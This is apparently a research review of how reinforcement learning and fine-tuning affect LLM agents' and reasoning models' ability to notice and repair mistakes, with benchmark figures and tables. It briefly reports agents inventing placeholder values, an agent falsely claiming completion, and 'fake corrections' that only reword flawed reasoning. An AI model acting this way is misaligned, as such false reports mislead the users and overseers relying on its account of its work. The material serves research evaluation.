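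This matters most where mistakes are irreversible. An agent that sends payments benefits little from getting better at repair if RL has also made it slightly more likely to send a wrong payment. Zhu and colleagues mention financial and database operations as examples, although they did not measure irreversible damage in any of their tests.

### Why single actions can get worse

During GRPO training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for the whole task rose by 0.331, while the average score for individual actions fell by 0.097. The same tendency appeared on FrozenLake.

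A likely explanation is that when an attempt succeeds, GRPO reinforces a careless program as strongly as the later fix. The agent also gets the same reward for succeeding on the second turn as on the tenth, so it has little incentive to be right the first time as long as it finishes within the limit.

GiGPO can distinguish a careless step from its repair when several attempts pass through the same state. This happens often in FrozenLake, where the model trained with GiGPO chose better actions than the untrained model both in ordinary states and after mistakes. On-policy training therefore does not always weaken first attempts. In DeepCoder-MT, two attempts rarely produce the same program, and GiGPO did not consistently improve individual actions.

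Rewarding each FrozenLake move by its exact Q* value also helped when turns were scarce, but few real tasks have such a score. Zhu and colleagues had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10 and used the ratings as rewards. The ratings did not provide consistently good guidance, particularly on BFCL.

The measured decline during training may be larger than the decline in actual use. Zhu and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of 512 states from the untrained model's trajectories. The policy may visit those states less often as training changes it, which would make its actions there matter less. The comparison of final models mostly avoids this problem because it takes half its states from each model.

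A separate analysis measured how far RL had moved the model from its original behaviour. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, the untrained model assigned only slightly lower probability to the RL model's actions than to its own. The average negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely actions, was 12.20 for the RL model's actions and 10.25 for the untrained model's. The difference was much larger over whole trajectories: for successful RL trajectories, the log of the ratio of the RL model's probability to the untrained model's averaged about 228.

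Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL teaches the model to combine individually plausible actions into long, successful trajectories. However, the figure for whole trajectories includes the model's reasoning and the figure for actions does not, so a change in its reasoning could account for much of the gap. A model also tends to give its own output a higher probability than another model does.

The same ratio for the untrained model's successes, about 26, is easier to interpret. RL made these trajectories more likely even though another policy had generated them. This is consistent with the mathematics of policy gradients, which give a larger update to an action the agent already takes fairly often than to a rare one. RL probably strengthened repairs that Qwen3-4B could already make some of the time.

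### Training with different turn limits

BudgetMix, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, changes only the interaction budget during training. For each task, it randomly picks a limit of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual number of turns, rounded up to a whole turn. On BFCL, where the usual limit is 24 turns, the possible limits are 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 17, 20, 22 and 24. The prompt tells the agent how many turns it has in total and how many remain. An attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of zero.

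With GRPO, all the attempts in a group have the same turn limit. Otherwise, the advantage would partly reflect which attempts were allowed more turns. Under a short limit, an agent that makes an avoidable mistake will often run out of turns, so training favours attempts that avoid the mistake. A long limit still lets the agent practise repairs.

Zhu and colleagues trained both Qwen3 models with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO, once with the full budget throughout and once with BudgetMix. Averaged over the four benchmarks, BudgetMix raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three quarters and about 1.3 with all of them. The next table compares the GRPO versions with the untrained models, again averaged over the four benchmarks and with eight attempts per task.

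| Model and training | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full budget | −1.7 | +4.0 | +7.4 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, BudgetMix | +5.7 | +9.8 | +11.7 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, full budget | −4.3 | +5.5 | +9.9 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BudgetMix | +4.6 | +11.3 | +14.2 | +12.5 |

Better individual actions explain at least part of the gain. During BudgetMix training, the average action score stayed level or rose slightly, and on FrozenLake it ended about 0.1 above the score from ordinary GRPO. Practice with short turn limits probably helps as well. The agent trained on the full budget always started with the same number of turns, so it never practiced planning for fewer.

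BudgetMix shows that a model can keep its performance on long attempts without getting worse at short ones. It is less certain whether the model also keeps its improvement in recovery, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes could match the old success rate even if it is worse at repairing them. Zhu and colleagues did not report how often BudgetMix models finished the task after the inserted mistakes.

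### Other explanations for the gain

A random move in FrozenLake differs from a mistake the agent would choose. An agent that knows the way to the goal can usually correct a random step by carrying on from the new square. If it misreads the map, the misunderstanding that caused its mistake may also keep it from recovering. When He and colleagues replayed an agent's own mistakes, letting it choose again did not help. Gains on inserted mistakes may therefore overstate how much RL improves an agent's recovery from its own. The 191 failed function calls suggest that the effect isn't limited to inserted mistakes, but each of those errors produced an error message. Long computer tasks are a harder test because errors in them often occur naturally and without any message.

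Work left unfinished by other agents could supply more realistic mistakes. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 198 examples from 111 software and terminal tasks. In each, an agent had submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. The next agent gets the original request and the faulty work, but no record of how the work was done and no warning that anything is wrong. Running a model on these examples before and after RL would test whether it can find and repair mistakes in work that looks finished, when the previous agent's errors are not in its transcript.

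Zhu and colleagues compare the RL model with the model before any training on these tasks, which limits what the experiment can show about on-policy training in particular. The RL model has had far more practice with the benchmarks, their rules and the format of their error messages, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on an expert's trajectories would also provide some of that practice. To show that the agent benefits from learning on its own mistakes, an experiment would need to start an SFT model from the same error states, ideally one with the same overall success rate as the RL model.

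It is also unclear how model size affects recovery, because the scores for single actions come from a model with 4 billion parameters. A larger model may already repair most simple mistakes before RL, which would leave less to gain, but it may also try more kinds of repair, which would give RL more to reinforce. Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of turn limits extends to other models of about 8 billion parameters, but that does not show how recovery changes in much larger ones.

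Some of the improvement could also come from persistence. If each repair attempt has a 20% chance of working, an agent that gives up after two attempts succeeds 36% of the time, and one that makes up to five succeeds 67% of the time, even if it is no better at choosing repairs. This still counts as recovery in the broad sense, but it requires enough remaining turns, and repeated attempts can do further damage.

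Persistence cannot explain the FrozenLake action scores, because they compare moves made on the same turn. But it could explain some of the difference in how often the two models finished the task. It could also affect the function-call test, since an agent that apologises and stops has not corrected the call. Counting how many repairs each model attempts and how often they work would distinguish persistence from better choices.

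### Giving up less often on AppWorld

An earlier experiment on AppWorld found a clear increase in persistence. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes training the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to carry out AppWorld requests by writing code. The training algorithm, LOOP, has the model attempt each task six times and calculates each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other five.

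The agent trained on only 24 task scenarios, with up to 40 turns per attempt. Its reward was the share of the task's unit tests that passed. Some tests check for unwanted changes to the apps, so an agent that sends money to the wrong person and doesn't correct the mistake can lose part of the reward. Partial credit also lets the agent learn from tasks that no attempt fully completes. The trained agent outperformed OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by 9 percentage points.

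Chen and colleagues counted several of the agent's behaviours as training progressed. The agent gave up after a failed call to an app about a third as often. Most of the other changes concern avoiding mistakes. The agent consulted the documentation about 60% more often and submitted several blocks of code at once, without waiting for the results, about a sixth as often. It also used the word "dummy", which had usually marked a made-up value such as a password, about a sixth as often.

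These counts are weaker evidence of recovery than Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Each version of the agent faced its own failures, and the trained agent's may have been easier to fix because it used the documentation better. An agent can also continue after a failed call without repairing it. Counting words is even less reliable, because an agent can stop writing "dummy" and still invent values.

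Chen and colleagues compared LOOP with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions and with methods that use fine-tuning on successful rollouts. LOOP completed more tasks than any of them. This supports using RL to train such agents, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from repairing mistakes, because the researchers did not start the agents from the same failures.

### Training without resets between tasks

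The experiments so far give the agent a fresh environment for each task, so its mistakes don't affect later tasks. In continuous use the environment isn't reset, and a file the agent damages on Monday may spoil a different task on Tuesday, when the mistake is far back in the transcript.

Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* that Romain Froger and colleagues tested agents on sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory and files carry over. *No Reset*, their paper from late 2026, built these sequences from two benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. Agents became less reliable as the session went on. Training agents with RL on whole sequences made them more reliable in continuous sessions and also helped on kinds of task outside the training data.

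Training over a session of several tasks changes the roll-in, the learning-to-search term for how the agent reaches the states it trains on. The agent starts later tasks in states that its own earlier work produced, including any damage. If training also credits early actions for success on later tasks, it can reward the agent for repairing a mistake that did not affect the task in which it occurred. But the agent can also do better over a session by ignoring outdated information or finding files more quickly, so an overall improvement does not show that it repairs more mistakes.

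Robots show a similar benefit from training without resets. *CRONOS* (2026) tested robot policies on four manipulation tasks in a row. Policies trained without resets did about as well on the first task as policies trained with them. On the second task, in sequences seen during training, the OpenVLA model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training with them. For another model, SpatialVLA, the figures were 33% and 18%. However, even a successful first task leaves objects in new places, so the second task begins in an unfamiliar state even if the robot has made no mistake.

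A controlled test of language agents would need to separate the benefit of earlier experience from the harm done by earlier mistakes. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their files and conversation between research tasks with agents that start each task afresh, using the same model and time limit for both. Experimenters could add a third group that also keeps its files and conversation, but with the earlier mistakes repaired. Comparing this group with the first would show how much those mistakes reduce later performance. If training on sequences of tasks improves recovery, the gap between agents with repaired and unrepaired mistakes should shrink.

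## Self-correction in reasoning: when the answer changes and when only the wording does

A model that solves a maths problem in writing also produces a trajectory, with each line of reasoning as an action, but no environment responds to it. The failed function calls in Zhu and colleagues' test came with error messages, but a dropped minus sign does not, so the model has to find the mistake by rereading its own text. Every mistake is recoverable while the model has tokens left, because it can return to the original question.

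Researchers can compare a model's answers before and after a supposed correction with the correct answer. This comparison shows whether the model fixed anything or only wrote that it was checking.

### Checking without an answer key

Early reports that language models could correct their own reasoning often relied on outside help. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In some earlier experiments, the software ended this loop as soon as the answer matched the answer key. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%.

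The answer key helps self-correction because it prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, but it also rewards guessing. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, self-correction with the key raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Two rounds of guessing among the remaining options, without repeating any, would have raised it to about 88%. Self-correction without the key lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 41.8%.

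Huang and colleagues also point out that reviewing an answer uses computation that the model could use for fresh attempts. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model reached 83.0% using nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent answers.

### Counting fixes and breaks

Suppose a share a of the first answers are right. On review, the model fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones. Then

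final accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

Reviewing helps only if (1 − a)f is larger than ab, where a is the fraction of answers that are right before review, f is the fraction of wrong answers that review fixes, and b is the fraction of right answers that it breaks. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks right ones.

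Some answers also change by chance. A model that discarded its first answer and solved the problem again from scratch would, on average, change as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The number of corrected answers is therefore evidence of self-correction only after we subtract the number that became wrong.

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had five models that answer without extended reasoning review their answers to 1,025 college-level materials science questions. The models corrected 233 wrong answers and changed 342 right answers to wrong ones, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. The accuracies they report imply that about 3,450 of the 5,125 first answers were right, so the models corrected about 14% of their wrong answers and spoiled about 10% of their right ones. Accuracy still fell because the models started with about twice as many right answers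 as wrong ones. To break even, they would have needed to correct about 20% of their wrong answers.

In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found an error that did not exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually repeated it. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a solution in this field takes nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem, so a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem often can't check its answer either.

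A useful evaluation of self-correction includes f and b separately, along with the accuracy of the first answers. An experimenter comparing two models should also have both review the same first answers, for the same reason that agents should start from the same mistakes.

### Why examples of corrections were not enough

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this ability directly in Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested the model on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After its first attempt, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to rewrite the solution, without revealing whether the answer was right.

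Kumar and colleagues first tried two methods of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs. STaR keeps transcripts in which the model corrected a wrong first answer, while Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer to a right one that the model produced separately. The table compares both with SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all the problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Broken |
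|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In STaR's training data the first answer is always wrong, so the model gets no practice at keeping a right answer. Adding examples in which both attempts are right made the model more cautious about changing answers, but it also corrected fewer mistakes. With Pair-SFT, after the same addition, the model's second attempt never changed whether an answer was correct. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then make trivial edits or none.

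The second failure is the mismatch expected from imitation learning. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts written by the original model, but worse at correcting the first attempts it now wrote itself.

A comparison on programming problems, using Gemini 1.0 Pro, supports the same conclusion. Pair-SFT and SCoRe repaired 59.8% and 60.6% of faulty programs written by another model. When each model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a different set of problems, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points between attempts for Pair-SFT and rose by 12.2 for SCoRe. Tests that start every policy from recorded mistakes make the comparison fair, but a policy can do well on them and still fail to repair its own mistakes.

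### Rewarding the improvement between attempts

On-policy RL trains the model on its own current mistakes, but Kumar and colleagues found that the model can still fail to learn to correct them. When they rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon almost stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, learning to answer correctly the first time earns as much reward as learning to correct, so the reward does not favour correction, the strategy that would also help on new problems.

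In the first of its two training stages, SCoRe rewards a correct second answer and strongly penalizes first attempts that differ from what the original model would write. The model cannot raise its reward by improving its first attempt, so it has to learn to write a better second one.

The second stage trains both attempts. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward is

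r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The last term is a bonus for improvement, and Kumar and colleagues recommend α greater than 1. The table shows the reward with α = 2.

| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 3 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |

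Kumar and colleagues add a bonus for corrections to the second attempt's reward, so a wrong answer followed by a right one is rewarded more than two right answers. If training also credits the bonus to the first attempt, the model could in principle learn to begin with a deliberate mistake. There is little sign of this in the results. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on MATH and fell by only 1.3 percentage points, or about two problems, on HumanEval.

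Before training, accuracy on MATH fell by 11.2 percentage points between the first and second attempts. After training, it rose by 4.4 points between attempts, a difference of 15.6. Almost all of this improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it changed from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share it changed from wrong to right rose by 1.2, or six problems out of 500. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong first answers before training and 14.5% after, a difference that could be chance.

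On HumanEval, it did learn to repair more. The share of problems it fixed rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share it broke fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

Removing the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain on MATH, to 2.2 and 2.6 points respectively. Each reduction amounts to about ten problems, so the evidence for each part is weaker than the evidence for the whole method. SCoRe's corrections also help when the amount of computation is held equal. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for corrections raised it by 10.5 points.

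### How often reasoning models change their answers

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of thought before they reply, and often keep going after reaching an answer, with phrases such as "let me double-check". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this behaviour in eight such models, with 3,427 solutions from each. They used another language model to mark every point where a possible final answer appeared, then compared each answer with the one before it.

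More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the previous answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures make reflection look less useful than it is, because most of the confirmed answers were right and needed no correction. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, unless the program that detected answers sometimes stopped the model too early. Their definition also excludes corrections made before the first answer, so if a model writes "wait, I dropped a sign" halfway through a calculation and fixes the error, it is counted as getting the answer right the first time.

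*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ make after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting rather than the reasoning. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

They then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the text off after that answer and asked the model to work out the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. It reached the right answer in 43 cases. But the researchers included only answers they knew to be wrong, so, as with an answer key, the model had no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. They also had no comparison in which the model tried again from the same point without the detailed instructions, so it is unclear how much those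 instructions helped. A newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitored its own work more effectively, so the results for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may not apply to current models.

### True, refused and fake corrections

A model may fail to fix an error even when it is pointed out. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted a prompt into the reasoning of Qwen3-8B that pointed out an early error, and sorted the responses into three types. A true correction identifies the error and fixes it. A refusal denies the error or leaves it in place. A fake correction edits the text but continues to reason from the original mistake.

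| When the prompt appeared | True | Refused | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 31.1% | 64.2% |

Fake correction is the clearest example of superficial self-correction. The drop in true corrections suggests that timing matters. By the second solution, the model has usually written much text that depends on the error, and changing one line doesn't fix the rest of that text. Computer-use agents can also notice an error without repairing it.

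Jiang and colleagues also compared the first solution in a chain of thought with the alternatives that followed. Across five models and two benchmarks, the later solutions were right in only about 1–8% of the cases where the first was wrong. In all ten comparisons, they changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found small net gains, but the counts are not directly comparable because Jiang's study divides the text into complete solutions, while Kang's divides it at every possible answer.

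### What training changes

Kang and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their versions before RL. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 percentage points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The two versions were correcting different mistakes, so this does not show that RL fails to teach correction. If the later version solves on the first try the problems that the earlier one fixed on review, only harder errors are left for it to correct.

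The outcome reward itself also favours the first answer when corrections rarely work. Rearranging the formula for final accuracy gives

final accuracy = f + a(1 − f − b).

Suppose a model gets 80% of first answers right, corrects 5% of the wrong ones and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Raising first-answer accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to final accuracy, while raising the correction rate by one point adds 0.2.

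*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which studies questions about videos, uses this formula to argue that the incentive to answer correctly the first time weakens as a model's reflection improves. If f is 0.5 and b is 0.05, an extra right first answer is worth only 0.45. In its experiments, reflection lowered accuracy before outcome-based RL and raised it afterward, while the accuracy of the first answer stayed flat. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents, whose actions improved after mistakes but not in ordinary states.

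Supervised training on corrections did little to help models fix wrong answers in Kang and colleagues' experiments. They built training sets in which between 0% and 100% of the solutions contained a wrong answer that the model later fixed. The rest contained only confirmations of right answers. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with no corrective examples, the chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one was 5.0%, compared with 5.3% when it was trained with only corrective examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%.

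One explanation, from *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), is that fine-tuning raises the probability of a whole solution without separating the decision to revise from the quality of the revision. The model can therefore learn to write text that looks like reflection without learning when to change its answer. RL at least rewards helpful revisions differently from harmful ones.

### Repairing errors that someone else inserted

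Reasoning models appear to correct errors much better when an experimenter inserts the error. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the models, including when a different model wrote the opening.

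| Model | No error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

Two of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, are reasoning models. QwQ's ability to correct mistakes depended heavily on a familiar writing style and largely disappeared when another model wrote the opening. DeepSeek-R1 did well whether or not the opening was its own. It is also by far the largest model, so its lead cannot be credited entirely to reasoning training.

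Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models that leave an error in place are unable to recognise it. The test puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own apparent error has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

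The fine-tuning data probably explain part of this. Words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", don't appear at all in the typical example from the ordinary datasets Tsui examined, but appear 170 times in the typical example from OpenThoughts3, a dataset written by a reasoning model. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from a similar source, the average blind spot shrank by 76%. The model corrected more errors in maths problems, even though almost all the traces were about other subjects.

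This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues' result, but the experiments vary different things. All of Kang and colleagues' training sets contained reflection, so every model learned to check its answers. Tsui compared a model that had learned to check with one that rarely did. Tsui's inserted errors are also often obvious once the model looks for them. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to check, but that finding its own mistakes is harder.

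### A new skill or more frequent use of an old one

Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error brought several ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts in accuracy. The table shows average accuracy over the three test sets.

| Ordinary model | No prompt | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.567 | 0.902 | 0.908 (DeepSeek-R1) |
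| phi-4 | 0.325 | 0.701 | 0.707 (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.045 | 0.793 | 0.894 (thinking on) |

RL probably made models more likely to use an ability they already had. Let c be the chance that a model starts a check after an error, and s the chance that the check succeeds. If every repair begins with a check, the repair rate is c × s. Adding "Wait" makes c close to 1, so s is about 0.90 for DeepSeek-V3. Its score of 0.567 without "Wait" then implies that it started a check about 63% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's score fits the same s with c close to 1.

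Other work supports this reading. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reviews studies that found reflection in DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 before any RL, although reflection alone did not make answers more accurate. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) concludes from similar evidence that outcome-based training amplifies an existing habit but does not teach a model how to recover from a particular wrong start. This reading also fits the mathematics of policy gradients, since RL can reinforce a useful check that the model already starts some of the time.

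However, the experimenter supplied "Wait" exactly where there was an error, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had to decide for itself when to check. That decision is a large part of self-correction, because a model that doubts every line may change many right answers to wrong ones. The test includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how many right ones "Wait" would spoil. On-policy RL can improve this judgement. In SCoRe's results on MATH, the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 30% to about 2%.

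The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of RL, because DeepSeek-R1's training included supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces. Tsui's experiment with Llama shows that such fine-tuning can remove much of the blind spot without any RL.

The models' own errors are a harder test. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They had the knowledge to correct at least that many, but they may have been unable to recognise the rest. The high value of s therefore probably applies to simple inserted errors and not to most mistakes that models make naturally.

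For inserted errors, the evidence favours the explanation that models could already correct them and RL made them do so more often. To settle whether this also holds for errors a model makes itself, an experimenter could collect answers from a model before RL, half of them right, and add "Wait" to each to prompt a check. The versions from before and after RL would both continue from these answers. If RL had only made checking more frequent, the two versions would correct about the same number of wrong answers and spoil about the same number of right ones. If the later version still did better, it would have become better at finding errors, or simply at solving the problems.

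### Rewarding the reflection as well as the answer

An outcome reward gives the same credit to a useful correction and an empty "let me check" if both solutions end with the right answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains on the step where the correction should happen. It compares two continuations of a solution that has just gone wrong, one that corrects the error and one that builds on it, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Training therefore also covers repairs that the model would rarely sample.

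Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, reward the quality of the reflection. They first fine-tune the model on critiques of its own solutions, keeping only the critiques that reach the right answer. Then they use GRPO with a reward that combines the outcome with a score from 0 to 10 from a stronger language model, which first checks whether the reflection is true. A reflection that calls a right step wrong, or approves a wrong one, scores at most 2. One that repeats the same faulty logic scores between 3 and 5, and one that finds and fixes an error scores at least 6.

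The full method raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 58.5% to 65.1% on four benchmarks. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training on either the outcome or the judge's score alone levelled off at around 42–44% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while training on both peaked near 49%. The finished smaller model scored 44.2% in the main evaluation, so the benefit of combining the rewards may be smaller than the gap at the peak.

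Wang and colleagues also report an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflection words that appear in solutions with a correct final answer. It rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model. But this ratio does not measure whether reflection helped. If every solution contained the same number of reflection words, the ratio would equal the model's accuracy, even if none of those words led to a correction.

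In a better test, each version of the model critiqued the same AIME 2024 solutions, written by another model that got 7 of the 30 problems right.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Right after critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After RL with the reflection reward | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The model corrected 9 of the 23 wrong answers, up from 1, without changing more correct answers to wrong ones. This is a large improvement for such a small test, but another model had made the mistakes.

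Before training, the model solved about 56% of these problems when it worked from the question alone but only 20% after reading the other model's solutions, so the faulty solutions seem to have misled it. After training, the figures were 63% and 50%, and with 30 problems that gap could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from relying less on a wrong solution and working the problem out again. That works in mathematics, where the question hasn't changed, but an agent that has already changed a database also has to deal with the change.

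## Noticing an error and repairing it in long computer tasks

An agent working across someone's email, calendar and files may make an error that has no visible effect for a long time. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked Kimi-K3 for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued without it. The error became apparent only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

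In another of their runs, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text did not appear. The terminal showed an empty prompt throughout, yet the agent decided that the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of actions. Both runs count as failures in a success rate, although Kimi-K3 needed to check an old assumption against the order history and EvoCUA-32B only needed to look at the screen again.

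### From 619 failures to 2,250 starting points

Hu and colleagues built CUA-Recovery to measure separately whether agents notice an error and whether they repair it. They started from MyPCBench, a set of mostly short tasks on a simulated personal computer with 17 applications. They joined these tasks into longer workflows in which one task needs a result from another, so a wrong figure in the first task carries over into the next. A program ran each workflow to establish the correct value at every step.

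Six agents then attempted the workflows. For each failed run, Hu and colleagues looked for the root cause, meaning the earliest action that spoiled the task and the agent never undid. They turned the 619 failures in the test set into starting points.

1. Experts repaired any unrelated mistakes before the root cause, so that each history contained only one error.
2. A program replayed the run up to the root cause and then for another 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps. Hu and colleagues skipped a depth if the run was too short or if the error had already become obvious by then.
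3. An agent took over from the replayed state, with the recorded steps as its own history.

This gave 2,250 states in total, falling from 602 immediately after the root cause to 231 at 25 steps. In the main test, each agent resumed its own failed attempts. It got no warning, could take up to 100 more steps, and saw only the 20 most recent screenshots. A language model read the agent's first three pieces of reasoning and judged whether the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work. A task counted as completed if at least one of three runs met every requirement.

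Planning and perception errors, such as opening the tax return for the wrong year, made up 57% of root causes. Execution errors, such as typing into the wrong field, made up 19%. In the remaining 24%, the agent stopped too early or ran out of steps.

The first clear evidence of an error appeared a median of 17 steps after the root cause. In 60% of the runs with such evidence, it appeared only at the final step, often because nothing had exposed the error earlier. In those runs, the delay equals the number of steps left after the root cause, so the median partly reflects how long these workflows are.

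### How often agents noticed and finished

The table compares each agent's completion rate on MyPCBench when starting from scratch with its results on its own failures. The ranges cover the six takeover depths, and agents are allowed three runs in both completion columns.

| Agent | Completed from a clean start | Noticed its own error | Completed after its own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
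| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its errors at any depth or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. An agent's skill at the tasks did not predict how well it noticed its errors. Kimi-K3 completed 13 times as many tasks as OpenCUA-72B from a clean start but noticed a smaller share of its own errors at nearly every depth. OpenCUA-72B's errors may have been easier to spot, since a click that does nothing is more obvious than a plausible figure from the wrong record.

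The table can't be used to rank the agents by their skill at recovery, because each one faced a different set of failures. GPT 5.5 supplied only 69 of the 2,250 states, while OpenCUA-72B supplied 683. The few workflows that GPT 5.5 failed were probably among the hardest.

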